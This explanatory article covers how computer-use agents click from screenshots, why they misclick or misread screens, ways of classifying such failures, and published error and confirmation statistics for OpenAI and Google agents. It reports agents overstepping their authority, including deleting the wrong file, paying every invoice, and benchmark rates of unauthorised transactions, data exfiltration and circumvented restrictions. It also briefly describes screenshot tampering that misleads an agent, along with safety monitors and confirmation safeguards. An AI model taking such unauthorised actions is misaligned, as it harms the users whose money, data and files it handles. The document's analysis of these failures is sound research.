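# Misclicks and misread screens: unintended actions by computer-use agents

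## How a computer-use agent sees the screen and clicks

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person would, by looking at the screen (through screenshots), clicking and typing. It can fill in a web form, copy figures from a spreadsheet into an accounts program, or change a setting in an application that has no interface for other programs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a research preview of one called Operator in January 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Google now offer models with the same ability to programmers, who build products around them.

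A computer-use agent can do harm by mistake. It may click the button next to the right one, misread an amount, or act on a page that has changed since the last screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model inside Operator, gave examples of mistakes in order of increasing severity: a typo in an email, the purchase of a wrong item, and the permanent deletion of an important document.

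### One turn of the loop

The model controls the computer only through a separate program, which developers call the harness. The harness takes screenshots, passes them to the model and turns the model's replies into mouse and keyboard events. In Google's guide to computer use for programmers, the harness sends the model the user's request with a screenshot, receives a suggested action, carries it out and takes a new screenshot. These four steps repeat until the task ends.

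Suppose a person asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, on a screen 2,560 pixels wide and 1,440 high. The harness captures the whole screen as an image, which may be larger than the model accepts. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the limit for the Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, and suggests 1,280 by 720 as a starting point. A later model, Opus 4.7, could take this screenshot at full size, but for a 4.6 model the harness halves its width and height, then sends it to the model with the request and the record of earlier steps.

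The model reasons in text about what the picture shows and what to do next. It then replies with a short structured message, in effect click(840, 612). The first number is the distance in pixels from the left edge and the second is from the top edge, as the tool description in *T2T Technical Report* (2026) explains. Because the model saw a half-size picture, the harness doubles both numbers, moves the pointer to (1680, 1224) on the real screen and clicks. Then it takes a new screenshot.

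OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide from mid-2026, lists nine possible actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting. A model can return several actions at once. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model clicks a search box, types a query and then takes a screenshot, all in a single reply, so it types before seeing what the click did. Researchers call the full record of observations, reasoning and actions in one task a trajectory, and most of what they know about failed runs comes from reading trajectories.

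### Grounding and bounding boxes

Grounding means turning a description, such as "the Pay button", into a place on the screen. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of building it into an agent. In a modular agent, one model plans the next step and describes it in words, and a second model finds the place those words describe. Information about position can get lost in the wording. An end-to-end agent, such as the commercial products from OpenAI and Anthropic, does both in one model.

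Researchers judge whether a click hit its target by drawing a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses an element. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026) writes the box as (x1, y1, x2, y2), which gives its left, top, right and bottom edges in that order. In the half-size screenshot, the Pay button might fill the box (780, 596, 900, 628), whose centre is (840, 612). Any click inside the box counts as a hit, while a click at (840, 640) is a miss because it lands twelve pixels below the bottom edge.

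Whether a click lands inside an element's box is a proxy for what the click does. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Click, Wrong Box* that clicking the label beside a form field often puts the cursor in the field, though the label lies outside the field's box, and that some parts of a box may not respond at all. They propose counting a click as correct if it produces the same outcome as clicking the intended element. Their rule is better for questions of harm, because a misclick, a click that lands on an element other than the one the agent meant, matters only to the extent that the other element does something different.

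### Coordinates, numbered marks and named elements

An agent that uses raw coordinates needs only a picture of the application. This is the method's great attraction, since every application has pixels, as *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes. But a pair of coordinates has no meaning without a frame, and models use different frames. Google's models place every point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the shape of the screen, and the harness converts it to screen pixels. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test on phone screenshots, told Claude to use a frame of 705 by 1,567, two other models to use the screenshot's actual pixels, and the rest to use the 1,000 by 1,000 grid. On the invoice screen, (840, 612) in the half-size screenshot is the real point (1680, 1224). On Google's grid, the same pair is the real point (2150, 881), which is far to the right of the first point and well above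 it.

Numbered marks let a model pick out part of the screen without giving coordinates. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for an OpenAI model that described pictures well but was poor at giving accurate positions in them. A separate program divides the picture into regions and prints a number on each. The model answers with a number, and the program looks up the matching region. A number printed at the centre of one region can fall on top of another, so Yang and colleagues mark the smallest regions first and put each mark at the point furthest from its region's edges. They also advise against using numerals on a picture already full of numbers, such as an invoice. If the program merges two buttons into one region, the model can't pick either button alone.

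An agent can also work directly from a list of a page's named elements. When a browser loads a page, it turns the page's code into the DOM, or document object model, a tree of the page's elements, their attributes and their text. From the DOM it builds a second tree, the accessibility tree, for aids such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to people who cannot see them. According to the *Accessibility tree* page of MDN, a standard reference for web developers, each object in this tree has a name, a description, a role (button, list, navigation bar) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. Playwright, a library for driving browsers from code, presents a button as the line `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, and the agent clicks it by passing back `e12`.

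Some things on a screen have no usable entry in the tree. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* mentions interfaces that a page draws as one picture, embedded video, remote desktops, and elements inside frames that belong to another site. For these, the agent has to go back to coordinates. A reference also expires when the page changes. Playwright then returns an error for the old reference, and the agent must read the page again. A coordinate doesn't expire in this way, because there is always something at that point on the screen, even if it is only blank space.

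Early agents mostly picked elements from a list, using a tree or marks. Zhang and colleagues describe a later move to having the model give coordinates directly. Zhou and colleagues see another shift in 2026, from clicking towards programming, where the model writes a short program that can mix clicks with other commands. OpenAI now recommends this approach for its model GPT-6 Astra. The approach does not eliminate the need for grounding. In OpenAI's desktop example, the program moves the mouse through a code library, and OpenAI instructs the model to take the positions from a screenshot.

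### Paying an invoice

In the earlier invoice example, the agent is asked to pay Harlow Print £1,250.00. The accounts page has a table of open invoices at the upper left, and clicking a row loads that invoice into a payment form at the lower right. The form has fields for the amount and a reference, a small "paid in full" checkbox, and a "Pay all" button with a "Pay" button just below it.

The agent first has to find the right row. If the table also lists a Harlow Paint, the agent may click accurately on the wrong row. This is a *wrong element* error, which Anthropic attributes to ambiguous instructions and similar-looking elements nearby.

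A different error can happen with the checkbox: a *near miss*, in which the agent chooses the right element but clicks just beside it. If the checkbox is 16 pixels wide on the real screen, it is 8 pixels wide in the half-size screenshot. An agent aiming for the centre then has 4 pixels to spare on each side, so an estimate that is 5 pixels off will miss. The problem gets worse on larger screens. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a screen 3,840 pixels wide, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide.

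Next the agent reads the amount due. Shrinking the screenshot blurs small print, so the agent can mistake £1,250.00 for £1,280.00. With *misread text*, the agent may enter the wrong amount even if every click lands where it should.

The agent enters the sum in two actions, clicking the amount field and then typing. The typing action doesn't specify a field, so the text goes to whichever element has the keyboard focus, meaning the one that currently receives keystrokes. This is normally whatever the last click selected. If that click missed, or if the page moved the focus on its own, "1250.00" ends up in the reference field, a case of the *wrong field in focus*. The sample code in Google's guide empties a field before typing, so a harness built on it would also erase the reference already there.

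Finally, the agent decides to click Pay, at (840, 612). Between the screenshot and the click, a notice loads at the top of the page and pushes everything below it down by 40 pixels. Pay all, which was 40 pixels above Pay, is now at (840, 612). Because of the *changed screen*, the click pays every open invoice, even though the agent made the right decision and located Pay correctly in the screenshot.

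### A coordinate that nobody scaled back

The remaining fault, the *scaling offset*, arises outside the model. To get from a coordinate in the screenshot to a point on the screen, the harness multiplies by the ratio of the two sizes:

screen x = screenshot x × (screen width ÷ screenshot width)

For the Pay button, this gives a horizontal position of 840 × (2560 ÷ 1280) = 1680 and a vertical position of 612 × (1440 ÷ 720) = 1224. If the programmer forgets this line, the pointer goes to (840, 612) on the real screen, which is 840 pixels to the left of the button and 612 above it. That spot appears at (420, 306) in the screenshot, in the middle of the invoice table, so the click loads another supplier's invoice even though the model located Pay exactly.

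The error grows with the target's distance from the top left corner of the screen. If the true position is *s* times the screenshot coordinate *x*, an unscaled click falls short by (*s* − 1) × *x*. With a factor of two, a menu icon at (10, 10) in the screenshot belongs at (20, 20) on the screen, so the click lands only ten pixels off in each direction and would still hit a large icon. Clicks on controls near the top left corner may therefore work while those at the bottom right miss by a wide margin.

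A programmer would probably notice a scaling error of a factor of two on the first trial run, but smaller errors are harder to spot. Anthropic's guide uses the example of a 1,512 by 982 laptop screen, which its sample code shrinks by a factor of about 0.88 to stay within the limits. A table row at (1000, 600) on that screen appears at (880, 528) in the screenshot. If the click coordinates aren't scaled back up, the click lands 120 pixels too far left and 72 too high, perhaps two rows up in the table, and the model seems unable to tell one row from the next.

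The offset can also go the other way. Screenshots on a Mac often have twice the resolution of the coordinates that the mouse uses, so the harness has to halve the model's coordinates. If it doesn't, the click lands twice as far from the top-left corner as it should, which is off the screen for a target at the lower right. Anthropic's May 2026 advice describes a mismatch that is harder to trace. The company's service shrank oversized images without notice before the model saw them, while the harness kept using the original size. The newest version of the tool rejects oversized images.

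### Why a click is hard to check

An agent could also pay the invoice through a dedicated tool, with a call such as pay_invoice("Harlow Print", 1250.00). A person can check that call and reject it, and so can a simple program with a list of approved suppliers and a spending limit. The call click(840, 612) is the same whether the button under the pointer is Pay, Cancel or Delete, so a reviewer also needs the screenshot, the scale between screenshot and screen, and some assurance that the page had not moved before the click. An element reference such as e12 is easier to interpret than coordinates but less informative than the payment call. A reviewer can look up the element's role and name in the snapshot it came from, but "button, Pay" does not identify the invoice in the form.

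After a click, the sample code in Anthropic's guide returns "clicked at" and the coordinates to the model, and the guide also allows a bare "OK". Either reply confirms only that a mouse event took place. The guide also says the harness should stop a batch of actions at the first failure, but a click on the wrong button doesn't count as a failure, so the rest of the batch goes ahead.

Google's newer models attach a statement of intent to each action, for example "Click the search box to type the destination." This helps anyone reading the trajectory afterwards, but it records only the intended target and would be the same if the click had landed on something else. A rule such as "ask the user before any payment" has the same problem, because the harness cannot apply it to click(840, 612) until something has established that there is a Pay button at those coordinates.

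## Telling a perception error from a bad decision

Suppose the agent in the invoice example clicks Pay all and pays every supplier at once. It may have aimed at Pay and missed, or it may have located both buttons correctly and decided to pay everyone. These errors need different remedies, because a sharper screenshot might prevent the missed click but wouldn't prevent the bad decision. Psychologists studied the same problem in people decades before computer-use agents existed, and their categories of error are a useful place to start.

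### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He sorted roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, by the point at which the action went wrong. Three of his classes apply most readily to agents.

In a *description error*, the person's intention is right but too vague, so more than one object fits it. For example, someone means to put the lid on a sugar bowl but puts it on a coffee cup with the same size opening. In a *mode error*, the person does something that would suit a different situation. Norman took the name from text editors in which the same keys enter text in one mode and give commands in another. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

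A *capture error* happens when a familiar routine takes over from a similar but less familiar one. Norman describes setting out for the fish shop, along a route almost the same as his way home, and arriving home instead. In a computer example from UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), someone edits a document for an hour, closes it, and clicks Yes without thinking when a box asks whether to close without saving.

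James Reason, a British psychologist whose examples Norman used, drew a broader division in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. If a person's actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the plan) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the actions went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, the error is probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting a drug for a patient with kidney problems makes a mistake.

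A bad plan can also be badly carried out. Under Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, failures of execution are slips and lapses "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate".

### The same classes in agents

When controls on a screen look alike, an agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong object. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examines failed agent runs, including one in which the agent should be working on the second page of a document but clicks the thumbnail of the third.

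Text typed into the wrong window is a mode error, the same fault as in Norman's text editor forty-five years ago. An agent might click the reply box in a webmail program and start typing even though the box didn't take the keyboard focus. Some mail programs treat single letters as commands when no text field has the focus, so typing the reply may archive or delete other mail. The typing would have been correct in the situation the agent's reasoning described.

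If a user asks an agent to fill in a form and save it as a draft, and the agent clicks Submit instead, it may have made something like a capture error. Most forms end with Submit, and James Reason holds that people fall back on a frequent, familiar response when something needed for the right action is missing. A model trained on many examples of completed forms could plausibly do the same, though one wrong click can't show that this was the cause.

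Lapses are easier to investigate in agents than in people. Suppose a user asks for a refundable hotel room, and forty steps later the agent books one that isn't refundable. The agent that Choi and colleagues describe receives the user's instruction at every step, but only the three most recent screenshot-action pairs. The word "refundable" would have been in the model's input when it booked the room, and the model failed to act on it. A cancellation deadline that appeared only on a screen at step five would no longer have been in the input. A person might call both lapses forgetting, but a programmer can check the input to see which one happened, and could fix the second by having the agent keep notes.

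A wrong plan can make a task fail even when every click is correct. In one example that Choi and colleagues give their annotators, an agent must convert marks in a spreadsheet to grades using a given scale, but it writes a formula with the thresholds reversed. The grades can be wrong even if the agent enters that formula in the right cell.

### Where the fit fails

A misread amount can be classed as either a mistake or a slip under Reason's scheme. Suppose an agent reads £1,250.00 as £1,280.00, types 1280 and clicks Pay. By Reason's questions this is a mistake, a fault in the plan, because the agent's actions went exactly as planned. But the plan was to pay the amount on the invoice, and that plan was sound. Reason also counts misidentified objects and signals as slips, and gives the example of a train driver who perceives a red signal as green because it is usually green at that point.

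Norman's mode error is closer, because the person's intention and execution are both sound but they misunderstand the situation. His largest group of examples comes from people using computers. This kind of error should have its own category for an agent that sees the screen only as a downscaled screenshot.

A single action can also involve both a perception error and a bad decision. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), when Operator had to copy long random-looking strings in testing, such as the keys that give programs access to a service, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and got some wrong. Misreading the characters was a perception error, but it followed from a bad decision to read them by eye when a reliable method was available.

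These classes are also hard to apply because they all depend on what someone intended. Norman analyzed only slips that the person or an onlooker had written down immediately afterwards, and he tried to find out what the person had been thinking. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. This text is often too vague to identify a target ("click the button to continue"), and even when it names one, the coordinates that follow need not depend on it. If the text names Pay and the click lands on Pay all, the model may have misjudged the position, or the text may poorly reflect whatever produced the click. An annotator who writes that the agent "meant" to click Pay has evidence only that its reasoning named Pay.

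This is less of a problem in a modular agent, where the planning model's description of the target is the input to the click.

### The counterfactual test

One can avoid some of this by asking whether the agent would have done the same thing had it seen the current screen correctly. If not, the error is perception-caused; otherwise it is intent-caused, meaning that the agent chose the action although it saw the screen correctly. Seeing correctly includes locating things correctly, so a near miss is perception-caused. "Intent-caused" doesn't imply malice. The reversed grade formula and the habitual click on Submit are both intent-caused.

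In the question, "this" must mean the effect of the action, such as paying every supplier, because the coordinates alone don't show what the action does. The word "current" covers the case where the agent reads its screenshot correctly, but a notice has pushed the buttons down the page since the screenshot was taken.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, March 2026) formally defines much the same idea as an agent acting on a mistaken perception of the screen and so performing an operation it would not authorise if its perception were accurate. The name adapts an idea from computer security that Norm Hardy set out in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority for one purpose and misuses it on someone else's behalf, because the system doesn't properly tie the authority to the thing it is for. A computer-use agent holds its user's authority to pay, send and delete,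 and it selects whom to pay or what to delete by pointing at pixels.

In the definition, *s′* is the screenshot as the model perceives it and *a* is the action the model produces from it:

a = f(s′)

The coordinates of *a* fall on some element of the real display, e_actual. The model intended to target e_perceived. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

e_perceived ≠ e_actual

In the invoice example, the model perceives Pay at (840, 612), but the element there is Pay all once the notice loads, and this mismatch makes it an event. Liu and colleagues list three causes: the model misjudges what is where, someone tampers with the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. They want one definition for all three because software that receives only the click cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary misclick, and they build a guardrail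 on that basis. They exclude cases where an agent correctly carries out a harmful request, since its perception is not at fault.

The definition and the counterfactual test usually give the same result, but they differ on two errors from the invoice example. In one, the agent misreads the amount and clicks Pay. The formal definition doesn't count this as an error, because the agent clicked the button it perceived, although the paper's informal wording would cover the case. The counterfactual test handles it better, because the agent would not have paid £1,280.00 if it had read £1,250.00.

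The scaling offset causes the opposite problem. The model locates Pay exactly, but the harness fails to convert the coordinates, and the click loads another supplier's invoice. Because e_perceived and e_actual differ, the click counts as an event under the formal definition. But the model already saw the screen correctly, so a better view would not have changed the click. The counterfactual test would therefore classify it as a bad decision, even though the agent did not choose to load the other invoice. Anyone applying the test needs to rule out harness faults first.

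In principle, a developer can run the test directly by restoring the screen, giving the model an accurate, current description of it, and seeing whether the agent repeats the action. One rerun isn't enough because a model can respond differently to the same input, and even ten reruns give only a partial answer if the agent deletes the wrong file in four of them. The description might also change the agent's behaviour without correcting a misreading, for instance by drawing attention to a button's name. People who study failed runs usually have only a recorded trajectory and have to infer the answer from it.

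### Three rules for labelling a failed run

Choi and colleagues rely heavily on the agent's reasoning text to classify failures. They label a failure a *grounding error* only if the agent names the correct target in its reasoning but misses it with the click or keystroke. Text typed in the wrong field counts as a grounding error if the agent named the right field and a missed click left the focus elsewhere. If the agent names a different target, the failure is either a *visual state misunderstanding*, such as taking a closed menu to be open, or a *cognitive failure*, such as pursuing the wrong step. A fourth class covers operations hidden behind a menu or a keyboard shortcut. A language model applies these labels and may give one run several.

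*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing how well AI models judge agents' work. Its human annotators read every screenshot, thought and action before deciding why a run failed. They tagged an *action error* when the plan and the target were right but the command was wrong, and a *perception error* when the agent misread text, missed a pop-up or responded to an element that wasn't there. They also had tags for planning and memory errors, and could give a run more than one tag.

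Papers use the word "perception" differently. Sun and colleagues classify a click that lands beside its target as an action error, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as the main way in which perception fails. The number of perception errors in OSReward leaves out misclicks, so it is not a full count of the errors that are perception-caused under the counterfactual test.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, assign each failed run a single cause. They first check that the agent really failed, since the benchmark's scoring may be wrong or the task impossible. Then they look for the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later symptom is more obvious. They sort causes into three tiers: planning and specification, execution and grounding, and verification and feedback. Their grounding category includes choosing the wrong control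 as well as the wrong coordinates, and they have no separate category for misreading the screen.

### A deleted original

A user asks an agent to delete the spare copy of a spreadsheet. The folder lists `budget.xlsx` and, on the row below, `budget (1).xlsx`. The agent writes "I will delete the duplicate", then clicks the upper row and presses Delete. This deletes the original instead of the copy, and the agent reports that it has finished.

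At least four different histories would leave this record. If the annotators somehow knew which one was true, their rules would probably give these labels:

| What happened | Choi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It aimed at the copy and clicked one row too high | Grounding error | Action error | Execution and grounding | Perception-caused |
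| It misread the names and took the original for the copy | Visual state misunderstanding | Perception error | Execution and grounding | Perception-caused |
| The list changed order just before the click | Grounding error | Action error, or an outside cause | Execution and grounding | Perception-caused |
| It read both names and judged the original to be the spare | Cognitive failure | Planning error | Planning and specification | Intent-caused |

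Annotators don't know which history is true, and the agent's one sentence of reasoning doesn't help much. "The duplicate" is the correct target, so a literal reading of Choi and colleagues' rule makes this a grounding error. Yet an agent that had misread the file names would have written the same sentence. The label can also depend on how much detail the agent gives, since the grounding label would no longer apply if the agent had written "I will delete the duplicate, budget.xlsx".

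The position of the click is some independent evidence. A click in the middle of the upper row suggests that the agent meant to click that row, while a click a pixel or two above the line between the rows looks more like a miss. A second screenshot, taken just before the click, would show whether the list had moved. Neither the position nor the screenshot would distinguish a misread name from a bad judgement about which file was the spare.

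The agent also failed to notice that it had deleted the wrong file. Choi and colleagues could add a cognitive failure for this, because their definition includes assuming that a failed action succeeded. Dong and colleagues would normally ignore it as a later error. But they look for the earliest failure that makes the run *unsuccessful*, and which failure that is may depend on the software. If the deletion was permanent, the click made the run unsuccessful. If the file went to a recycle bin, the agent could still have restored it and deleted the copy, so one could argue that the missing check was the decisive failure.

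Annotators disagree about why agents fail. Dong and colleagues had two AI models from different companies label 150 runs separately, and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 on whether the agent had failed or the benchmark or task was to blame, but only 0.41 on why the agent had failed. When the researchers removed the screenshots, one model changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13, so even the first question needs screenshots as well as text. Shares of failures are not directly comparable between studies that use different labeling rules.

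### Is a harmful mistake "misalignment"?

When OpenAI released Operator, its system card put all harmful errors under one heading. The card grouped risks by which of three parties might be "misaligned": the user, who might ask for something harmful; the website, which might be hostile; or the model, which might make "a harmful mistake". It later described such a mistake as an action "misaligned with the user's intent".

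Some readers objected that "misaligned" implies purpose. AI safety researchers usually call a model misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users don't want, and a model that clicks the wrong row is just inaccurate. Also, if "the model might be misaligned" means that it makes mistakes, none of the three headings in OpenAI's scheme is left for a model that does harm deliberately.

The defence is that safeguards often don't depend on the cause of an error. If an agent must ask before it sends an email, the user can catch a wrong address whether the agent misread a name or picked the wrong person. OpenAI's longer phrase is also easier to defend than its shorter one, because an action can be out of line with what a user wants even if nobody meant it to be. Sun and colleagues also use "alignment" broadly. They score successful runs for it, and an accidental click on an advertisement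 lowers the score.

The broad meaning is workable for deciding when an agent should ask permission, but poor for deciding what to fix or whether a model can be trusted with more authority, because both depend on the cause of the error. James Reason warns against inferring an error's cause from the size of the damage, because people tend to assume that a fatal accident must come from a huge blunder when it may have come from a common slip. Calling a model misaligned because its error did harm can lead to the same mistake. In OpenAI's tests, one of Operator's serious errors was sending an email to the wrong recipient. The system card gives no cause, and Operator could have clicked the neighbouring name in a list, misread an address or chosen the wrong person.

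## What developers have disclosed about errors in released agents

The misaddressed email was one of 13 errors OpenAI counted before releasing Operator. The count is in Operator's system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests. The company's next few cards omit such a count and mostly report how often an agent asks the user before it acts, which is easier to test but only indirectly related to how often the agent makes mistakes.

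### Thirteen errors in a hundred tasks

OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to set, such as making purchases and managing email. It ran the model without the safeguards it later added to the product. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes.

The other five errors were somewhat irreversible or possibly severe. The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery. In the remaining two cases, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.

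OpenAI doesn't give a cause for the email error or any of the others, so we can't tell from the card how many of the 13 came from misreading the screen.

A sample of 100 is also too small to give a precise error rate. If the prompts were a random draw from everything users would go on to ask, and no prompt produced more than one error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate (by Wilson's method) is about 8% to 21%. For the five serious errors, it is about 2% to 11%.

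These intervals don't account for how OpenAI chose the prompts. It predicted what people would ask before the product had any users. If real users set longer or more unusual tasks, the true rate could lie outside both intervals.

### Asking before acting

OpenAI's main remedy was confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before it takes effect. The company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. It then trained Operator to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or doing anything else that affects the outside world.

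OpenAI tested whether Operator asks for confirmation when it should, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. When an action needed confirmation, Operator asked for it 92% of the time on average. This measure, called recall, doesn't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

The company also states that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. If that applied equally to the five serious errors, it would leave about one in every 200 tasks. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%, and the figure is hard to square with 92% recall unless users are excellent checkers. If the agent asks in 92% of risky cases, and users catch a share *c* of the wrong actions put to them, the share of errors prevented is

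0.92 × *c*

For the reduction to reach 90%, users must catch about 98% of the wrong actions they are asked to confirm. If they caught three in four, the reduction would be 69%. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the agent asks for confirmation as often when it is making a mistake as when it isn't. Even so, the 90% figure probably describes how much confirmations can help an attentive user who knows what the right answer looks like.

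In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model inside Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. In an addendum to o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported a score of 94% on the same confirmation test and 100% on its financial transactions. It did not repeat the count of errors. The gain of two percentage points is about 12 of 607 tasks and could be due to chance.

The next agent, ChatGPT agent, combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a terminal for running commands. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives its confirmation recall as 91.0%. The same table lists the original Operator at 90.8% and the o3 version at 92.1%, both lower than the company had first reported. OpenAI adds that 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent asked for confirmation but the grading missed it. Scores for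 the same model also changed by one or two points between cards, about as much as the models differ from one another, so I would not read a trend into these figures.

The scores are much higher for the most serious actions. ChatGPT agent asked every time before it completed a financial transaction or changed who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before it sent a high-stakes message. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. OpenAI also tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of sharing private data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. This is weak evidence, since an agent that leaked data in a quarter of such tasks would still pass all of them about one time in ten.

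### Watch mode and refusals

On some websites, including email sites, Operator used a watch mode that did not rely on the agent to ask the user. In this mode, the agent pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and the user can resume the task on returning. ChatGPT agent switched to watch mode when it entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed in it for the rest of the task.

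In watch mode, the user can see the real screen, which is better than reading the agent's account of it. But the software can detect only whether someone is there, not whether they are checking. A click on Send also takes effect before the user can object. Watch mode should work best for errors that are visible for a while before they do harm, such as a wrong name in the address field while the agent writes the message.

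Watch mode is also a poor fit for long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a much stronger model, that the model took roughly 40 minutes each on a set of computer-use tasks, and few people will watch for that long. Later that month the company described dots, agents that run all the time on their own computers. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set rules in advance for what a dot may do, and a separate check takes place before it acts.

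Operator also refused some tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks. In OpenAI's tests on artificial examples, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. The advantage of refusal over the other safeguards is that the agent can usually recognise a forbidden task from the user's typed request, before it reads the screen. The drawback is that the agent can't do the work. In the July card, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version.

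### Google's description of a misclick

Google is more direct than OpenAI about misclicks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 2025) warns that the model can misinterpret "a user's goal or webpage content" and so click the wrong button or fill in the wrong form. Possible results include failed tasks and leaked data. The warning covers both bad decisions and perception errors, but the card gives no rate for either.

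It does give success rates, such as 69.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a test of tasks on websites. The failure rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, because giving up on a purchase and spending the user's money on the wrong item both count as failures.

Google DeepMind handles confirmation somewhat differently from OpenAI. It trains the model to recognise high-stakes actions, and it also runs a separate system that monitors the model's actions and can require the user's approval. Its terms forbid programmers from bypassing a required confirmation. The monitor could catch a risky click that the model misjudged, but only if the monitor identifies the button correctly. Google gives no recall figure for either the model or the monitor.

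### Deleting files and putting them back

OpenAI used training to build a single confirmation policy into Operator's successors. By March 2026 it had instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written confirmation policy that comes with the model's instructions, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI can revise this text quickly, and programmers who build on the model can adjust it for their own products. A product may therefore ask for confirmation less often than the model did in OpenAI's tests.

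GPT-5.4 and the earlier GPT-5.2 both scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmation on a revised version of the confirmation test. Because the test had changed, the 0.94 isn't comparable with ChatGPT agent's 91.0%.

The same card reports a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destructive actions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86, slightly below the 0.88 of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and above the 0.76 of GPT-5.2-Codex. In a second test, a model must undo its own changes at the end of a long session without disturbing work that a simulated user has done in the meantime. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 for perfect reversion and 0.53 for preserving the user's work, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.01 and 0.08.

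These tests concern files and workspaces rather than clicks, and OpenAI describes the reversion cases as challenging, so the scores are not error rates for computer use. They do complicate the classification of eight of Operator's 13 errors as easy to reverse, which assumes that a person notices the error and knows what the agent changed. Asking the agent to undo its own changes could make things worse if it can't tell them from the user's.

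### What GPT-6 Astra's 2.4% measures

The biggest improvement OpenAI has reported came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 2.4% on an internal computer-use safety benchmark, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). The company chose the tasks to elicit misbehaviour, so neither score is an estimate of how often the models misbehave in everyday use.

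OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind in more detail. The agent works in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and items that resemble one another, but each can be done safely. OpenAI then records whether the run led to an unwanted outcome. These are the overall rates and the rates for four of the seven kinds of outcome, with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default:

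| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The test is mainly about overstepping, where the agent does something it had no authority to do. The other three categories are service disruption, weakened security and circumvented restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, also mentions unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls.

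OpenAI scores runs by their outcome, whatever the cause, so its results can include perception errors. If an agent confuses two customers with similar names and emails one customer's records to the other, the run would presumably count as data exfiltration, whether the agent misread the name or chose carelessly. The same misreading while filling in an internal report might not fit any category. Astra also clicks more accurately than Sol (92.7% against 76.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a clicking benchmark), so better perception may explain some of the improvement, though no one can work out how much from the published figures.

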